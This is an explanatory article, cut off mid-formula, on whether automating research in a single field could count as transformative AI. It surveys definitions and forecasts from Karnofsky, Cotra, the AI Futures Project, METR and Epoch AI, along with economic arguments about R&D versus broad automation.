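# The AI scientist as a milestone: could automating research in one field transform the world?

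## What "transformative AI" means and where the AI scientist comes in

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set out this definition for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, to explain which kind of AI it wanted to prepare for. Forecasters, economists and policy researchers have since adopted the term, and several have changed its meaning.

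One route to such a transition runs through science. An AI scientist is an AI system, or a set of them, able to do everything that human scientists do in a field. Some forecasters treat its arrival as the milestone to watch, while others think that the automation of ordinary jobs would matter more. Inside that dispute sits a narrower question: could an AI scientist in a single field, say biology or chip design, transform the world by itself? (The phrase has two namesakes, which are different things: The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to produce machine-learning papers, and the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed as a safer design, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.)

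### Karnofsky's definition

Karnofsky defined the term twice. The rough version is the comparison with the two revolutions. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three tests (the labels are not his):

- The science test: AI systems can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology, and that technology ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
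- The jobs test: AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or for more than half of the world's wages.
- The AI-technology test: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes the main driver of such a transition.

He claimed that anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one too, but not that the two coincide.

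The AI scientist falls under the science test, which doesn't require contributions in more than one field. Karnofsky wrote of AI making major contributions to science or engineering "in one field or many", and one of his examples is AI that accelerates particular, highly important areas of science while remaining limited in others. His later milestone, PASTA, covers science and technology as a whole. He also listed technologies that he thought could be transformative in principle, including a far better ability to understand and modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap and clean energy, and radically improved manufacturing. Each falls more or less within one family of disciplines. He offered the list as his own impressions and expected other people's lists to differ.

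The science test is hard to apply in advance because Karnofsky made a world-changing result part of the condition, and historians could judge that only afterwards. An AI system that did all the research in Byzantine history would fail, however brilliant its work. An equally capable system in energy research might pass, but perhaps only decades later, when people had agreed on what caused the changes. The definition therefore allows that automating a single field could be enough, but gives no evidence that automating any particular field would be.

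Karnofsky used the word "unaided" to clearly distinguish the AI he had in mind from the AI of 2016. He allowed that human scientists might still contribute and that a mixed team might be faster than AI alone. In a laboratory science, "all the necessary functions" presumably includes handling samples and instruments as well as thinking. If so, the definition is much harder to meet in chemistry than in mathematics.

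### How it differs from general intelligence and superintelligence

Three older terms for advanced AI describe what a machine can do, and all three require broad ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence means a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term. A machine that fitted any of these descriptions would probably pass his jobs test, but AI could also be transformative if it excelled in only a few domains and had ordinary or poor abilities everywhere else.

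More recent work at Google DeepMind weakens the contrast a little. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. They suggest that human-level AGI may bring a series of transformative changes, driven by breakthroughs across many areas of science and technology, rather than a single step change. Fields could then speed up at different times, though in a world that already has AGI.

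Other writers set a stricter standard. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. An AI scientist confined to one field could not qualify, whatever it discovered. The choice of definition has a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast for "transformative AI" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used. Of the definitions discussed here, only Karnofsky's leaves open whether automating research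 in a single field could qualify.

### How large a change

Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, taking Karnofsky's comparison too lightly. The mistake is understandable, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. To show how large a change the definition means, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than those associated with the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

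The data come from Muehlhauser's longer study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which he published as his personal view, not the funder's. The six measures are life expectancy, economic output per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. By his figures, average life expectancy worldwide varied by perhaps five years between 1000 BCE and the start of industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

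The early numbers are rough reconstructions, and Muehlhauser found no usable long-run series for happiness or social ties. He also thought it quite plausible that the industrial revolution was not the primary cause of everything that followed. Most of the curves bend between about 1800 and 1880, and the very large gains took many decades, so someone living through the first years of such a transition might have seen little of it in the statistics.

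The most interesting entry in Muehlhauser's comparison for the AI scientist is the Scientific Revolution of the 17th century. He puts it among the events that moved the six measures far less than industrialisation did, yet Karnofsky had given a similar speed-up of science as an example of what transformative AI might bring. The two views are compatible if the benefits of faster science arrive a century later, after other people have supplied the factories, fuel and customers. But in that case, a leap in knowledge would not by itself be a transformation in Muehlhauser's sense. Similarly, he thinks a universal cure for cancer would be a huge benefit, but expects its effect to be vastly smaller than that of AI able to automate most human labour.

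For changes that fall short of an industrial revolution, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, supply a scale. They count a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They then sort such changes by breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and extremity (how large they are for their time), which gives three levels:

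| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, typically with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The measures of human progress themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

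Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to their "radically transformative". An AI scientist could have enormous effects and still fall short of that level. If it remade medicine but left the rest of the economy much as it was, its effects might belong in the top row of the table, or perhaps the middle one.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced radical change alone, and they credit clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors. But they also write that one critical technology seems to have driven each revolution at first, with the domestication of plants driving the agricultural revolution and steam power the industrial one. The most likely way to reconcile these claims is that a single technology can start a radical change if it sets off progress in many others. If so, the influence of an AI scientist's field on neighbouring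 fields would matter at least as much as the field's own speed of progress.

### Three separate questions

The claim that automating research in one field could transform the world bundles together three questions, and the answers can come apart.

1. Can AI do all the research in the field?
2. Does the field then advance much faster?
3. Does that faster advance change the world?

Karnofsky's science test requires a yes to the question about AI's ability. On the speed of the field he stated a belief, that AI capable of such broad contributions would probably accelerate the research dramatically. The effect on the world he settled by wording, since only a technology with the right historical consequences counts. Sarma and colleagues make a similar separation for AI in general, between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and they trace much of the apparent disagreement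 among forecasters to people having different targets in mind. (Not all of it, though. They find that people with the same definitions and the same data still reach very different conclusions.)

Automating research in a field may not transform the world, because the field may not advance much faster, or its advances may not change much outside it. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited. Slow experiments keep an automated field from advancing much faster, and slow approval and adoption limit how many people can use its discoveries. AI could also settle every open problem in some branch of mathematics without anyone outside the subject noticing for years.

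Even without complete automation, AI might speed up a field considerably by doing most of the work and leaving the rest to people. The size of the speedup would depend on how slow the remaining work was.

### Growth, welfare or power

People can disagree about what counts as changing the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the political scientist Allan Dafoe's definition, which covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Automating research in one field could easily meet one of these standards and fall well short of another.

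Economists mostly look at growth, and they use a few terms that need defining. Research and development (R&D) is the work of discovering new things and turning them into usable products and methods. Productivity is output per unit of input. The most common measure, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), is labour productivity, typically gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces) per hour worked. It is an imperfect measure of technology because it can rise when workers just get more equipment. If a bakery buys a second oven of the same model, each baker makes more loaves per hour, but nobody has learned anything new about baking.

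Total factor productivity corrects for the oven. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours worked)

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, and a third of income goes to capital. The growth in capital then accounts for 1 point of output growth and the growth in hours for about 0.7, which leaves roughly 1.3 points for total factor productivity. RAND describes this remainder as generally the best stand-in for technological progress. An AI scientist's discoveries would show up in it only once firms had put them to use.

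Even economists set very different thresholds for "transformative". *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it as total factor productivity growing at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If the average is about 1 per cent a year, that means growth of 3 to 5 per cent, which would double productivity in roughly 14 to 23 years. An earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), mentions that some observers use a much higher threshold of at least 30 per cent annual growth in total output, about ten times the average of the industrial age. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years. Automating a single field might plausibly meet the lower threshold without coming close to the higher one.

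Welfare is harder to measure than economic indicators and arguably matters more. The 2024 draft treats social welfare, including health, happiness and meaning, as the final objective, and the economic indicators as partial evidence of it. But the indicators can diverge from welfare. Agrawal and colleagues point to work showing that GDP misses free digital goods, and to a model in which AI raises productivity but leaves countries that import it worse off because monopoly suppliers take the gains. A field such as medicine might look better judged by welfare than by growth, since years of healthy life are worth far more to people than their contribution to output suggests.

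The balance of power between states can shift with hardly any economic growth. Nuclear weapons came out of a fairly narrow body of physics and engineering, and they permanently changed how great powers deal with one another. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still place them on their lowest level, because the effects stayed mostly within one domain. Someone who cares mainly about the balance of power would probably rank them much higher, and would have reason to worry about an AI scientist in weapons research long before it measurably affected GDP.

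## Why some forecasters made the automation of research their milestone

Karnofsky's 2016 definition covered many kinds of AI. In 2021, in a series of essays on when transformative AI might arrive, he concentrated on one kind, which he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of systems.

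Other forecasters have since narrowed the milestone further, from automating all of science to automating AI research, and then to automating only the programming within AI research. They usually expect a narrower milestone to be reached sooner, but they also have more to explain about how reaching it would transform the world.

### Karnofsky's argument for PASTA

Karnofsky's reasoning goes roughly like this:

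1. Technological progress needs ideas, and ideas need minds. Computers already help scientists, but people still have to do the parts that computers can't, and the number of people grows slowly.
2. AI that could do every part of the work would lift that limit, because anyone with enough computers can copy software. The copies could be temporary, and they could run at different speeds.
3. Some of the ideas that AI researchers had would concern AI itself, including cheaper ways to run AI researchers and ways to make better ones.
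4. More ideas would then mean more AI researchers, who would have more ideas, and so on.

A made-up example shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need a year to halve the cost of running an AI researcher. The same budget then pays for 2,000, who halve the cost again in six months, and then for 4,000, who do it in three. The total time never reaches two years, no matter how many halvings follow. But the example assumes that each halving is no harder to find than the last and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and neither assumption is safe.

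Karnofsky argued that PASTA systems could be enough for explosive progress even if they were only as good as humans at making more PASTA systems, though he also thought they might edit their own minds and set off an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement). AI might qualify as PASTA even if it couldn't negotiate a treaty or teach a class of seven-year-olds, so the argument doesn't require artificial general intelligence. He introduced the term PASTA partly to get rid of what he saw as baggage in the debate over general intelligence.

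Still, PASTA is broader than it sounds. The definition covers all of science and technology, from writing papers to designing manufacturing processes, and Karnofsky expected AI to pick up generic skills along the way, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming. Systems that could together do all this could probably do most office work too.

A concrete milestone also made forecasting easier. Karnofsky pointed out that no measure of "how transformative AI is" rises steadily and can be extended into the future. Impressions of progress also mislead, because computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. He preferred to estimate when underlying trends, such as the size and cost of AI models, would reach the level that a particular ability requires. He put the chance of something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative at more than 10 per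 cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

### Cotra's lower bar

The forecast that Karnofsky found most informative came from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. In 2022 she moved her dates earlier, partly because she changed her mind about what the model would have to do.

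When Cotra wrote the report, she pictured a model that could do almost all the tasks remote workers can do, especially those in scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, if it sped up AI progress manyfold. On this view, the faster progress produces a later generation of AI that automates the rest of science and does the world-changing research.

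Cotra illustrated the effect on dates with deliberately simple arithmetic. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to build an AI able to do science in general. If they had AI developers that made the field ten times as fast, they would need about one year. The date of the AI developer would then be nearly as informative as the date of the AI scientist.

She also had reasons to expect the AI developer to arrive early. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so a smaller model might be enough. AI development produces unusually good training material, because most of the reasoning behind a piece of code shows up in the code in some form, whereas a biology paper doesn't contain all the thought and experimentation that went into it. And she no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, an ability she still expected to be expensive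 to train.

Her dates moved as follows:

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 view | 2022 view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not stated | 2036 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

The lower bar comes first in her list of reasons, ordered roughly by importance, but it explains only part of the shift. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Progress on several benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations, and she now allowed for growing investment and for AI's own help with research. She also expected the new numbers to be volatile. Her original model used much too low a rate of improvement for AI algorithms, with efficiency rising 30 per cent each year against an actual 200 per cent, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog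 Astral Codex Ten.

A reader of the 2022 update questioned the lower bar. He objected that Cotra's reasoning assumes human labour is the main constraint on AI research, when computing power limits even many small experiments. If he is right, AI systems could do nearly all the work of AI research without making the field ten times as fast, and general AI scientists wouldn't follow within a year.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

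By 2026 Cotra had moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and she thought powerful AI was close enough for exact wording to matter. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that for somebody who expects it within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The term "AGI" was no longer much help, because people couldn't agree on whether AGI already existed. In an earlier issue, Cotra described rejecting the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI.

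Her replacement is a thought experiment. Take all the humans out of a sector, leave the machines, and see what happens to output. In farming, output would fall by 100 per cent, just as it would have done in the year 1000, because tractors and combine harvesters don't farm by themselves. She then marks three thresholds:

| Threshold | Effect of removing all the humans |
| --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps disastrously, but not to zero |
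| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if all the AIs were gone |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because the humans were only getting in the way |

Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She uses "AI production" to mean everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants. She expects these two domains to set the pace for every other sector.

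She thought AI systems had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked if they had. If giant teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, they would likely get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might take another couple. Supremacy would follow within a further year, since parity would in effect mean millions of researchers instead of thousands. Counting from 2026, this puts parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031. AI production would come later, mainly because it would require using AI in enough places and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate.

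PASTA doesn't separate supremacy in AI research from supremacy in AI production. A company could reach supremacy in AI research while people still built every chip and power station, so its AI would depend on human labour to keep running. Once AI reached supremacy in AI production, Cotra thinks humans would be worse than useless for practically any goal with a measurable result in the physical world. Forecasters can also differ most about the physical side. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra considers this nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen.

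### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from a still narrower milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is roughly Cotra's parity test, applied to programming instead of AI research as a whole. The milestone leaves out "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The group separately forecasts a much broader milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

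The group at first relied on METR's time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered his requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

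In a later update the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on the revenue of AI companies and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work thanks to AI. They prefer the uplift method, which in its simplest version is a short calculation. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from the middle of 2026, that puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

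The starting value is uncertain, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and starting from that value, the same calculation gives nearly four years. The group found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

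### What a narrow milestone is good for

AI research is an attractive milestone partly because it may be the first field that AI automates, for the reasons Cotra gave in 2022. People working in AI have not always expected this. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for a 2017 paper, the median forecast was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061, but that AI research would not be automated until about 2104. These answers are inconsistent, since AI research is one of those tasks. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents hadn't thought very hard about the questions, and neither date deserves much weight.

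A narrow milestone is also easier to test. One of Karnofsky's readers complained that nobody could judge whether a forecast of the year transformative AI arrives was correct. By this reader's figures, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so the computer age might already qualify as transformative. Karnofsky agreed that the term was too vague to give to professional forecasters. It is much clearer what would count as replacing an AI company's programmers.

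But no company is going to dismiss its whole technical staff to test whether AI can replace them, so forecasters have to estimate the answer from partial measurements. Cotra admits that adequacy will probably pass unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely manage it. And the abilities that are easiest to measure may not be the ones that matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software engineering tasks that would take people years or decades, provided that the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs little original thinking. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. Evidently, a lot of AI research is hard to check or needs new ideas.

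The most important reason for watching AI research is that automating it may bring about larger changes, so the milestone could give people time to prepare for them. The arrival of general AI scientists might come too late to serve as a warning. This advantage depends on the software loop sustaining itself and on the resulting AI being good at other sciences as well as at improving AI. Another reader of Cotra's update doubted the second condition. He accepted that automated search could find many small improvements to AI systems, but didn't see why those would add up to a new way of learning that could handle science in general.

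### How much the date depends on the milestone

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, forecasts the automation of AI research as a whole, not only its programming. His median date for AI automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is in 2032 (late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another). He assumed that AI could automate between a quarter and a half of research and development tasks in January 2026, and that the efficiency of AI software was then improving fivefold a year. He calls these inputs "basically educated guesses" and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

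Forecasters expect broader abilities much later. An author at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, in an essay from around the time *AI 2027* appeared in 2025. Full automation of remote work is close to the ability Cotra had in mind in 2020. Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers used the most demanding definition, which covers every task that human workers do, including physical work. The survey is also by far the oldest forecast in the table below, which may partly explain why its predicted date is so late.

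| What the AI must do | Forecaster | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder: an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose AI for software engineering | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| Automate more than 99% of AI research and development | METR, February 2026 | 2032 |
| Automate all remote work | Author at Epoch AI, 2025 | About 2045 |
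| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2017 | About 2061 |

The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates slightly earlier. A third member of the group, Brendan Halstead, puts the chance of the automated coder arriving at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these updated forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments slowing it down.

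The table overstates the effect of the definitions, because the forecasters differ as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland are two years apart on the very same milestone. A cleaner comparison holds the forecaster fixed. At the start of 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave these chances for the end of that year:

- 10 per cent for near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its rate of progress.
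- 5 per cent for AI that beats the world's leading expert in any domain, at a comparable cost in time and money.
- 2.5 per cent for self-sufficient AI, which could survive and multiply if all humans died.

So the probability halves with each step up, even for somebody who thinks that the first milestone would lead quickly to the others.

The choice of model can affect a forecast more than the choice of milestone. Kwa points out that an earlier version of the AI Futures model had a parameter for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and that changing it alone could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year difference is larger than the gap in the table between Kokotajlo's dates for the automated coder and the automation of all remote work.

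### Does automated research have to be faster research?

The reader who found "transformative AI" too vague had a similar complaint about PASTA. Its definition covers the activities "needed to speed up" science but sets no minimum speed-up, so the effect could be marginal. Computers already do so much calculation, simulation and illustration that a scientist of the past might think most of science had been automated, yet growth did not explode. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation could also take years, with growth continuing at a familiar pace.

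Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than ever before. He acknowledged that this wasn't self-evident and that his essays hadn't tightly proven it. He based the claim on the feedback loop, projections of economic growth not limited by population, and the enormous potential of particular technologies.

Kwa's model gives a way to check the reader's example. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks very quickly and people do the rest, then human labour goes further by a factor of

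1 / (1 − *f*)

At 90 per cent automation the factor is 10, and at 99 per cent it is 100. The last few percentage points therefore matter far more than the reader's example suggests, at least while human labour limits the work. Even so, a tenfold gain spread over ten years is only about 26 per cent a year.

AI research also needs computing power, and this weakens the effect a great deal. In Kwa's model, research output is

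(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes. His assumptions imply that α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. A hundredfold gain in effective labour then multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. His simulations mostly reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, but the greater part of that increase comes from the growth in computing power that he assumes. He made the model deliberately conservative, and AI with much better research taste than people could get more out of each experiment. Without that, almost complete automation of AI research gives a useful boost but no explosion.

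Like PASTA, most of the newer milestones don't require research to speed up. Parity, the automated coder and Cotra's 25 per cent test all concern how much losing its people or its AI would hurt a company. A company could pass any of them while advancing no faster than it does today, if a lack of computing power held it back. Cotra's 2022 milestone is the exception, because it requires AI progress to become many times faster. Anyone who puts a date on it has to forecast the size of the speed-up as well as the abilities of the AI.

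## The view that automating ordinary work matters more than automating research

In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will change the economy mainly through broad automation, which means AI taking over ordinary work, most of which isn't research. The forecasters who narrowed the milestone, by contrast, all think research is the thing to watch, though they disagree about how much of it AI must automate.

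Erdil and Barnett were responding to the heads of three AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had talked about curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had compared AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he expected AI's effect on science to surpass everything else. Erdil and Barnett complained that nobody had backed this emphasis on research with a rigorous economic argument.

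Erdil and Barnett still think that AI able to automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, even if people used it for nothing else. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022, so two extra points would double its pace. That might be enough to meet the lower of the economists' thresholds for "transformative". Erdil and Barnett disagree with the AI companies because they think automating ordinary work would do more than automating research.

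### How they get to 20 per cent

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that compiles the productivity figures, splits the growth of labour productivity into three parts: more capital per hour worked, a more skilled workforce, and total factor productivity. Erdil and Barnett use these figures for the United States:

| | Percentage points a year, 1988–2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9 |
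| Growth of total factor productivity | 0.8 |
| Contribution of privately funded research | 0.2 |
| Contribution of public research | 0.2 |

Erdil and Barnett take their figure for private research from the Bureau. For public research they rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who studied how productivity changed after Congress altered the research budgets of five federal agencies. Erdil and Barnett infer from this study that public research accounts for about a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or 0.2 points. Private and public research together contribute 0.4 points, which is half of total factor productivity growth but only 21 per cent of labour productivity growth. About half of labour productivity growth came from extra capital, and Erdil and Barnett credit much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing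 knowledge.

The private figure is too low for this purpose, because the Bureau designed it to count only the benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid for the research. (Economists call these spillovers too, although they pass between firms and not necessarily between fields.) Suppose a drug company develops a treatment, and a competitor studies it and makes a better one. The competitor's gain counts, but the first company's own earnings don't. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), the direct part appears separately, as an estimate that private research added another 0.20 points a year to GDP growth between 1987 and 2007. The Bureau warns that the two kinds of estimate aren't exactly comparable. Adding them anyway would bring the total for all research to about 0.6 points, nearly a third of labour productivity growth.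 (A newer series, FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, attributes 0.3 points of labour productivity growth to research in 2024 but nothing in 2021, so single years tell us little.)

The 0.2 also depends on an assumed rate of return, which the technical note gives as 30 per cent. The Bureau multiplies the yearly increase in the stock of research by this rate, then divides by the previous year's output, so doubling the rate would double the contribution. Fieldhouse and Mertens find returns of 140 to 210 per cent for public research outside defence, so the two halves of Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 are based on very different rates of return. The Bureau had many studies to support its 30 per cent and I wouldn't call it arbitrary, but the 20 per cent is not a precise share.

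A deeper limitation of growth accounting is that it attributes growth to its immediate cause. The economists Jones and Tonetti give the example of a combine harvester that replaces dozens of workers. When a farm buys one, the accounts record more capital per worker, even though somebody first had to invent the machine. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) starts from the standard theory of growth, in which income per person stops rising in the long run once productivity does. On that theory, the half of growth that came from extra capital would eventually have stopped without new technology. Research's share of total factor productivity growth is then the better guide to its contribution, and on Erdil and Barnett's own numbers that share is one half.

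They reply that total factor productivity varies between countries and periods for many reasons besides research, so it is hard to credit research with most of it. This seems right, since engineers in another country can read the same journals as American engineers and still work in badly run factories.

### Why the wage bill matters

Erdil and Barnett's simplest argument is that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate whatever work costs the most. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If research wages were $1 trillion and all wages $20 trillion (round numbers to show the ratio), AI that did a tenth of all work almost free of charge would release labour worth $2 trillion, twice as much as replacing every researcher would.

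They make the same point with elasticities, which measure the percentage rise in output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, and they estimate that the one for research is about a fifth of that. Ten per cent more labour would then raise output by about 6 per cent, and ten per cent more research would raise it by little more than 1 per cent. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they consider an unsupported assumption, its elasticity would be only about 0.3.

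As a check, they compare these contributions with national spending. Extra capital accounts for about 50 per cent of labour productivity growth and private research for 10 per cent, and the country spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, so both ratios are five to one. The match may well be a coincidence, because firms decide how much research to do by what they expect to earn from it, whereas the Bureau's 10 per cent is designed to count only benefits that go to others.

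Wages have the same defect as a measure of what research is worth. Jones and Summers try to include the benefits to everyone by comparing the growth of the whole economy with the cost of all its research, including the failures:

benefit per dollar = (*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

Here *g* is the growth in income per person that a year of research brings, *x* / *y* is the share of income spent on research, and *r* is the discount rate, which is how much less a future dollar counts with each year of delay. (Elsewhere *r* stands for returns to research.) With growth of 1.8 per cent, research spending of 2.7 per cent of income and a discount rate of 5 per cent, each dollar spent on research brings benefits worth about $13. Jones and Summers put the figure at over $10.

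That calculation attributes all growth to formal research, which Erdil and Barnett dispute. If research caused only a fifth of growth, the same formula would give a return of a little under $3. Jones and Summers also consider slow adoption, the need for new equipment and learning by doing, which all lower the return, and still find it high under plausible assumptions. But these are average returns, and an economy that suddenly did far more research might get much less from each additional dollar.

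Erdil and Barnett point out that a company captures only a small part of the value of its research, so they expect companies to use AI mostly for other work. This is a good reason to expect most of the revenue to come from ordinary work, but it is a poor guide to which use will change the world most. Jones and Summers mention electricity, the computer and the Human Genome Project, where the inventors may have gained little compared with everyone else. Governments can pay for research that companies neglect. According to the Bureau, much public research has returned little, while a few projects, including the defence research behind the internet, have returned enormous amounts.

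### Machines that build machines

The best theoretical support for Erdil and Barnett comes from Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models that they revised in 2025. They compare an economy that automates only production with one that automates only research. In the simplest case of automated production, machines can do everything workers do:

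*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines and *L* is the fixed number of workers. *A* is the productivity of machines and *B* is the productivity of workers. Today extra machines are of limited use without people to operate them, but in this economy machines can build and run more machines, so output grows exponentially even if nobody invents anything.

Land and natural resources would slow this down, and Trammell and Korinek have a version that includes them. In the long run, output then grows at

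growth of technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

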